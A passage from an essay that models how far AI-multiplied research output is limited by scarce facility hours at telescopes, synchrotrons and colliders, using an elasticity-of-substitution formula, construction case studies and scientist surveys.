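Commissioning could get faster too. At the Linac Coherent Light Source, a machine-learning system now tunes the electron beam in 15 to 20 minutes, a job that used to take staff hours, and doubles the beam's quality by a standard measure of how tightly it holds together. If machine learning worked as well on other parts of a new accelerator, staff could bring the accelerator into use much sooner. But commissioning also reveals broken parts and leaks, which people have to fix by hand.

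AI's larger effect may be on funding, if it makes new equipment a better investment, as Forethought expects, and makes society rich enough to buy more of it. Private donors already give large sums to some projects. Besides the donations for the Giant Magellan, donors pledged about €860 million for the Future Circular Collider in December 2025. That is only about 5 per cent of the collider's estimated cost, but AI could make many more people able to give such sums.

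Extra wealth speeds up construction only if somebody spends it on facilities. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request would increase funding for AI research and postpone new beamlines at NSLS-II within the same programme. Politicians could decide that better AI makes expensive instruments less necessary, even if scientists think it makes them more necessary.

Governments can also shorten their own procedures. The Department of Energy's new rules, approved in August 2026, let it give the organisations that run its laboratories control of many projects under $300 million. They also allow some permanent construction before CD-3 if the design is mature enough. It is too early to know how much time this will save. The department had already given SLAC's director control of the workshop project, and still does not expect it to be finished until 2030.

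Builders also depend on suppliers. Only a few workshops in the world can make the largest mirrors, and each of the Giant Magellan's seven main mirrors takes about four years to cast and polish. Under US law, many NSF-funded projects must use American steel, construction materials and manufactured products, which narrows the choice further. AI might even slow construction at first, because companies building data centres compete with laboratories for electricians, transformers and power.

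Better engineering is also unlikely to resolve a dispute like the one over Maunakea. An AI could find a less damaging building plan or a better site, but people who object to any new telescope on a sacred mountain are not raising a technical problem.

The Graphite Reactor at Oak Ridge, built during the Second World War, is the strongest evidence that construction doesn't have to be slow. Workers began building it in February 1943, and it started up nine months later, in November. Ernest Wollan and Clifford Shull later used it to develop neutron scattering, the technique that today's neutron sources are built for. The reactor was much simpler than the European Spallation Source, but its engineers had almost no experience to draw on, since the first reactor of any kind had started up only in December 1942.

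The army could build that quickly because it had ample money and did not need anyone's consent. It forced about 3,000 people off the land, some with only a few weeks' notice. Few people would want to build a telescope that way, but the example suggests that many of the years in a modern schedule come from choices about money, safety and consent. A government could change those choices, though doing so would involve tradeoffs.

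Facilities can be built quickly when the site and money are ready. The ESRF installed its new storage ring in nine months, after years of preparation. SLAC won approval in September 2024 to start a $716 million project that will double the energy of its superconducting accelerator, and expects to finish in early 2028. Both projects reused an existing tunnel, so the builders avoided most of the arguments over where to build.

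In January 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced plans for Lazuli, a private space telescope that would have a larger mirror than Hubble and could launch as early as 2028. The donors don't need a vote in Congress or an agreement between governments, and the designers plan to use proven technology where they can. If Lazuli launches near that date and works, it will show that a wealthy donor can build a large space telescope in years instead of decades. Lazuli would not replace Webb, whose much larger, colder mirror needed technology that NASA had to invent.

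## How output responds when researchers multiply and hours do not

A large new facility can take 20 years to complete, so for the next several years most fields that depend on such facilities will have about as many hours of facility time as they have now. If the number of researchers grew tenfold, the increase in discoveries would depend on how far the researchers could substitute for those hours. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem.

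### A model of one field

Let L be the number of researchers in the field, including AI researcher-equivalents. Let H be the facility hours available each year, and e the results that each hour yields. The field's output, Y, is:

Y = (aL^p + (1 − a)(eH)^p)^(1/p), where p = (s − 1)/s

If L, H and e all equal 1 today, output Y is also 1, and a Y of 2 means twice today's output. The number a sets how strongly output responds to additional researchers at the start. If a is 0.5, 1 per cent more researchers would raise output by about 0.5 per cent, and so would 1 per cent more hours.

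The number s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can replace hours. If a field could buy both, and hours became 1 per cent more expensive relative to researchers, the field would raise its ratio of researchers to hours by s per cent. If s is 0, extra researchers add nothing, which is the strong form of the bottleneck claim. If s is between 0 and 1, output rises with the number of researchers but never passes a ceiling. If s is 1, the formula becomes Y = L^a × (eH)^(1 − a), and there is no ceiling.

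When s is 0.5, p is −1, so ten times as many researchers give Y = 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8. As the number of researchers grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and Y approaches 2. The table shows Y for several values of s, all with a at 0.5.

| s | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Ceiling | 10 times the researchers, e doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
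| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 4.5 |

A second tenfold increase in researchers adds very little output when s is 0.5, but doubles it when s is 0.8. The ceiling of 16 at 0.8 has little practical importance, because a field would need about 780 times as many researchers to reach half of it.

Doubling e has the same effect as doubling the hours, and it raises output more when researchers are plentiful. If s is 0.5, doubling e would raise output by 33 per cent today and by 83 per cent after a tenfold increase in researchers. Extra researchers may therefore achieve more by improving what each hour yields than by writing more papers about the same results.

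Some changes would raise e only modestly. Better selection of proposals might add about 8 per cent, and perfect scheduling at DESI could add at most 16 per cent. If one telescope achieved both, output after the tenfold increase would be 2.2 times its original level instead of 1.8. Better analysis can raise e much more. At the LHC, improved methods raised the projected significance for Higgs pairs by as much as having 3.2 times as much data would have. If e rose that much across a whole field, ten times as many researchers would multiply output by 4.8, with s still at 0.5. That is far too optimistic for most fields, but it shows how much output depends on e.

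### Estimating the elasticity

Nobody seems to have estimated s for telescopes, beamlines or colliders. The closest estimates are for capital and labour across whole industries or economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite values between 0.3 and 0.7. If s were in that range for a facility-bound field, ten times as many researchers would produce between 1.3 and 2.4 times as much output. But firms can respond to scarce machines by buying more of them or changing what they make, so these estimates may not apply to astronomy.

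The value of a is uncertain too. With s at 0.5, a tenfold increase in researchers multiplies output by 1.4 if a is 0.3 and by 2.7 if a is 0.7. In a competitive market, economists can infer a from the share of income that goes to workers. That method doesn't work here because most academic users pay nothing for facility hours.

The work of AstraZeneca's crystallographers provides a crude check. Between 2004 and 2023, they increased their datasets more than tenfold but only about doubled the structures they produced. If the team's staff and supply of proteins had stayed the same, and a were 0.5, an s between 0.5 and 0.6 would fit those numbers. But the extra datasets were probably worse than the old ones, the numbers come from one company, and a lot else must have changed in 19 years.

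The gains that scientists report from AI so far are too small to show how large s is. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists save nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time back into research. If they work 40 hours a week, that is like having 21 per cent more researchers. With a at 0.5, the formula then gives 9 per cent more output if s is 0.3 and 10 per cent more if s is 1, a difference too small to detect. The size of s matters only once the number of researchers has multiplied several times over, so a field could speed up smoothly for years even if its output will eventually reach a low limit.

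The formula also treats each year's hours separately, which suits a beamline better than a telescope. Astronomers can use any observation in the archive, so the data available to them keep growing even when H stays the same. Hubble's archival output has at least tripled without extra yearly hours. Fitting the formula to those yearly hours would therefore give a high value for s, part of which would reflect hours from earlier decades.

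### From one field to all of science

Suppose 20 per cent of research depends on shared facilities and can at most double, while the other 80 per cent grows tenfold. If the two parts are independent, total output rises by a factor of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4. If each part needs results from the other, a harmonic mean fits better, and the total rises by a factor of 1/(0.2/2 + 0.8/10) = 5.6.

The harmonic mean is the one-field formula with s set to 0.5. It has the same form as Amdahl's law, which gives a program's overall speedup when only part of it runs faster. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies that law to single research projects. If a stage takes 5 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it 100 times faster, the project saves less than 5 per cent of its time.

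The table shows how the total changes with the share of research that depends on facilities.

| Share that can only double | Growth if fields are independent | Growth if each needs the other |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.6-fold | 8.3-fold |
| 20% | 8.4-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 50% | 6.0-fold | 3.3-fold |

Dependence between fields matters more as the unconstrained part grows. If the other 80 per cent of research grew 100-fold, total output would rise 80-fold if the fields were independent, but only ninefold if each part depended on the other. In the second case, total output could not rise more than tenfold, however much the unconstrained part grew.

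There seems to be no standard estimate of the share of science that depends on facilities, and rough estimates vary enormously with what they count. The study of the Shanghai synchrotron sorted research into 117 disciplines that use a synchrotron and 135 that don't, so 46 per cent of disciplines use one at least sometimes. That figure is far too high as an estimate of dependence, because most papers in many of those disciplines involve no beam time.

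Counting papers gives a much lower figure. The ESRF accepted 988 proposals in 2023. If each of the world's 30 or so large synchrotrons accepted as many, and each proposal led to one or two papers, synchrotrons would account for 30,000 to 60,000 papers a year, or 1 to 2 per cent of the more than three million that researchers publish. Adding telescopes, neutron sources, colliders and microscopes would probably bring the share to several per cent.

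But other researchers rely on these papers. AlphaFold depended on measured protein structures, for example, and biologists who have never visited a synchrotron now use its predictions. The harmonic mean is therefore a reasonable approximation for structural biology and drug discovery, but a poor one for mathematics, which could continue without these facilities. For science as a whole, the answer probably lies between the two columns, closer to the first if the share is only a few per cent.

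The assumption of tenfold growth elsewhere may also be wrong. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model and sets out scenarios for faster research. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI capabilities and rise by as much as 15 or 16 times if AI took over every stage that isn't physical. Anthropic presents these as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts.

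If the rest of science only doubled, a twofold cap on facility-bound fields would not change the total. A tenfold increase is within the range of Anthropic's scenarios, but those scenarios are for fields that need almost no equipment. Much of biology and chemistry needs animals, reagents and people at a bench, even when nobody has to apply for facility time. Those fields could reach their own limits well before growing tenfold.

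### How much intelligence can add

Amodei thinks the amount a superior intelligence would add to science varies by field. He rejects both the view that it would solve every scientific problem in days and the view that shortages of data and social obstacles would leave it with almost nothing to add. He wants people to estimate the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what period. In the one-field model, this return is the output that one more researcher adds. With s at 0.5, a tenfold increase in researchers reduces it to about a thirtieth of its present value.

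His view that superintelligence might not help particle physicists much implies that s is close to 0 while they have only the present accelerators. That seems too pessimistic for measurements of known particles, since physicists have already got much more out of old collisions through better analysis. It is more plausible for the question he raises, how to choose between theories. Some theories differ only in what they predict at energies the LHC can't reach, so no analysis of the existing data could be enough to choose between them.

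Amodei is much more optimistic about biology. He argues that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries, perhaps one a year, which are often new tools or techniques for measurement. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. One of his reasons is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

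In the model, a new measurement tool raises e. Doubling e doubles the ceiling, so a field that kept inventing tools might never get close to it. This seems the best argument against treating facility hours as a fixed limit, but how well it applies depends on the kind of tool a field needs. CRISPR required a clever idea and ordinary laboratory equipment, and many groups could adopt it quickly, whereas the brighter beam at the ESRF required a new storage ring and 20 months without users. AI researchers might think of better detectors and beamlines every week, but somebody would still have to pay for and install them.

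Amodei also points out that many experiments have to happen in sequence, because each builds on the last. The formula leaves this out. Successful applicants to the ESRF synchrotron wait six to eleven months between the application deadline and their experiment. A project that needs three visits, each planned from the results of the one before, would spend at least a year and a half waiting. Ten times as many researchers could plan many such projects at once, but no single project would finish sooner unless the ESRF changed its procedures.

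### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a set of tasks that must all be done by people or machines. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. This makes every task a "weak link", because total output would stay finite even with an infinite amount of all the others. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023. On this account, most growth came from using machines for more tasks, because improving machines at the same tasks soon runs into limits.

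They also use the model to simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060.

Their evidence for an elasticity below 1 includes the share of income that goes to computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income peaked at about 4.3 per cent in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. When something becomes abundant but can't easily replace other things, its price falls so far that people spend a smaller share of their income on it.

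If facility hours and researchers are complements, hours should become more valuable as researchers become abundant. With s at 0.5, 1 per cent more hours raises output by 0.5 per cent today and by 0.9 per cent after a tenfold increase in researchers. A funder that wanted the most research for its money would then spend a growing share of its budget on facilities. If funders found that extra hours had not become more valuable, that would suggest s is close to 1.

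However, Jones and Tonetti's forecasts do not apply to telescopes. In their model, the weak links are tasks that people still do, while machines keep getting better and more plentiful. At a shared facility, the machine is scarce and labour is abundant. A shortage of machines should be easier to fix in the long run, because society can build more telescopes but can't quickly produce more people. In the short run, the scarce input limits output in the same way in both cases.

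### Getting around physical limits

Other writers expect weak links to matter less. In response to Jones and Tonetti, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that the economy will grow by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario it attributes to them. It also expects automation to come sooner than they do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and people in the AI industry to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks.

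Faster automation alone would not help a facility-bound field. It would bring the extra researchers sooner without adding telescope hours, so the field would approach its ceiling earlier. The optimists also need to argue that AI would raise e, H or s.

Forethought makes arguments of that kind, and they affect different parts of the model. More investment in equipment would raise H, but only after years of building. Better-designed experiments would raise e, perhaps within months. Forethought also argues that progress elsewhere could make up for slow fields. This is the calculation that gives 8.4-fold growth, and it works well as long as the other fields don't need much from the slow ones.

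Robots and computers could also take over more of the work at facilities. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Scientists already use AI for some of these decisions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that those exploring a new direction often ask the AI what to investigate, although they usually supply the specific research question themselves. If AI becomes good at choosing hypotheses, testing them is likely to be the next step that limits research output.

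### The backlog of untested hypotheses

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

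The gap between 41 and 25 per cent is too large to be chance in a random sample of that size. But Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI. Frequent users are the most likely to have more ideas than they can test.

The bottleneck claim predicts a growing backlog, but a growing backlog doesn't show that output has stopped growing. Suppose a laboratory has 12 ideas a year and tests 10, so its backlog grows by two a year. With AI, it has 30 ideas a year and tests 20. Its backlog now grows by 10 a year, although it is testing twice as many ideas. A backlog can also shrink without any extra testing if researchers use AI to find and discard their weakest ideas.

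The survey is even weaker evidence about shared facilities, because a chemist without a technician and an astronomer without telescope time could both report a growing backlog. Hall quotes James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, who says that automated laboratories can still do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. Those are problems in ordinary laboratories, and a university could relieve some of them by hiring people or buying robots, but that would not give an astronomer more time on the Webb telescope.

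Some of the delay comes from checking AI output rather than from equipment. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of the saved time on this checking, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. Better AI could reduce this work. Codreanu says in an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the tasks AI may still do poorly continue to hold back discovery. This applies to checking and laboratory work as well as access to instruments.

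Liao and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the scientists they surveyed expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. This is compatible with a serious bottleneck, because under the formula, adding researchers raises output for any s above 0. Even at an s of 0.3, ten times as many researchers would raise output by about a third.

Facilities could get much better evidence from their users. A synchrotron could ask applicants how many finished samples they have waiting and whether that number has changed since they began using AI. A growing stock of good samples would suggest that beam time is the limit, while a constant stock would suggest that sample preparation is. If the synchrotron also recorded the number of results that groups of different sizes got from the same number of shifts, economists could begin to estimate s.
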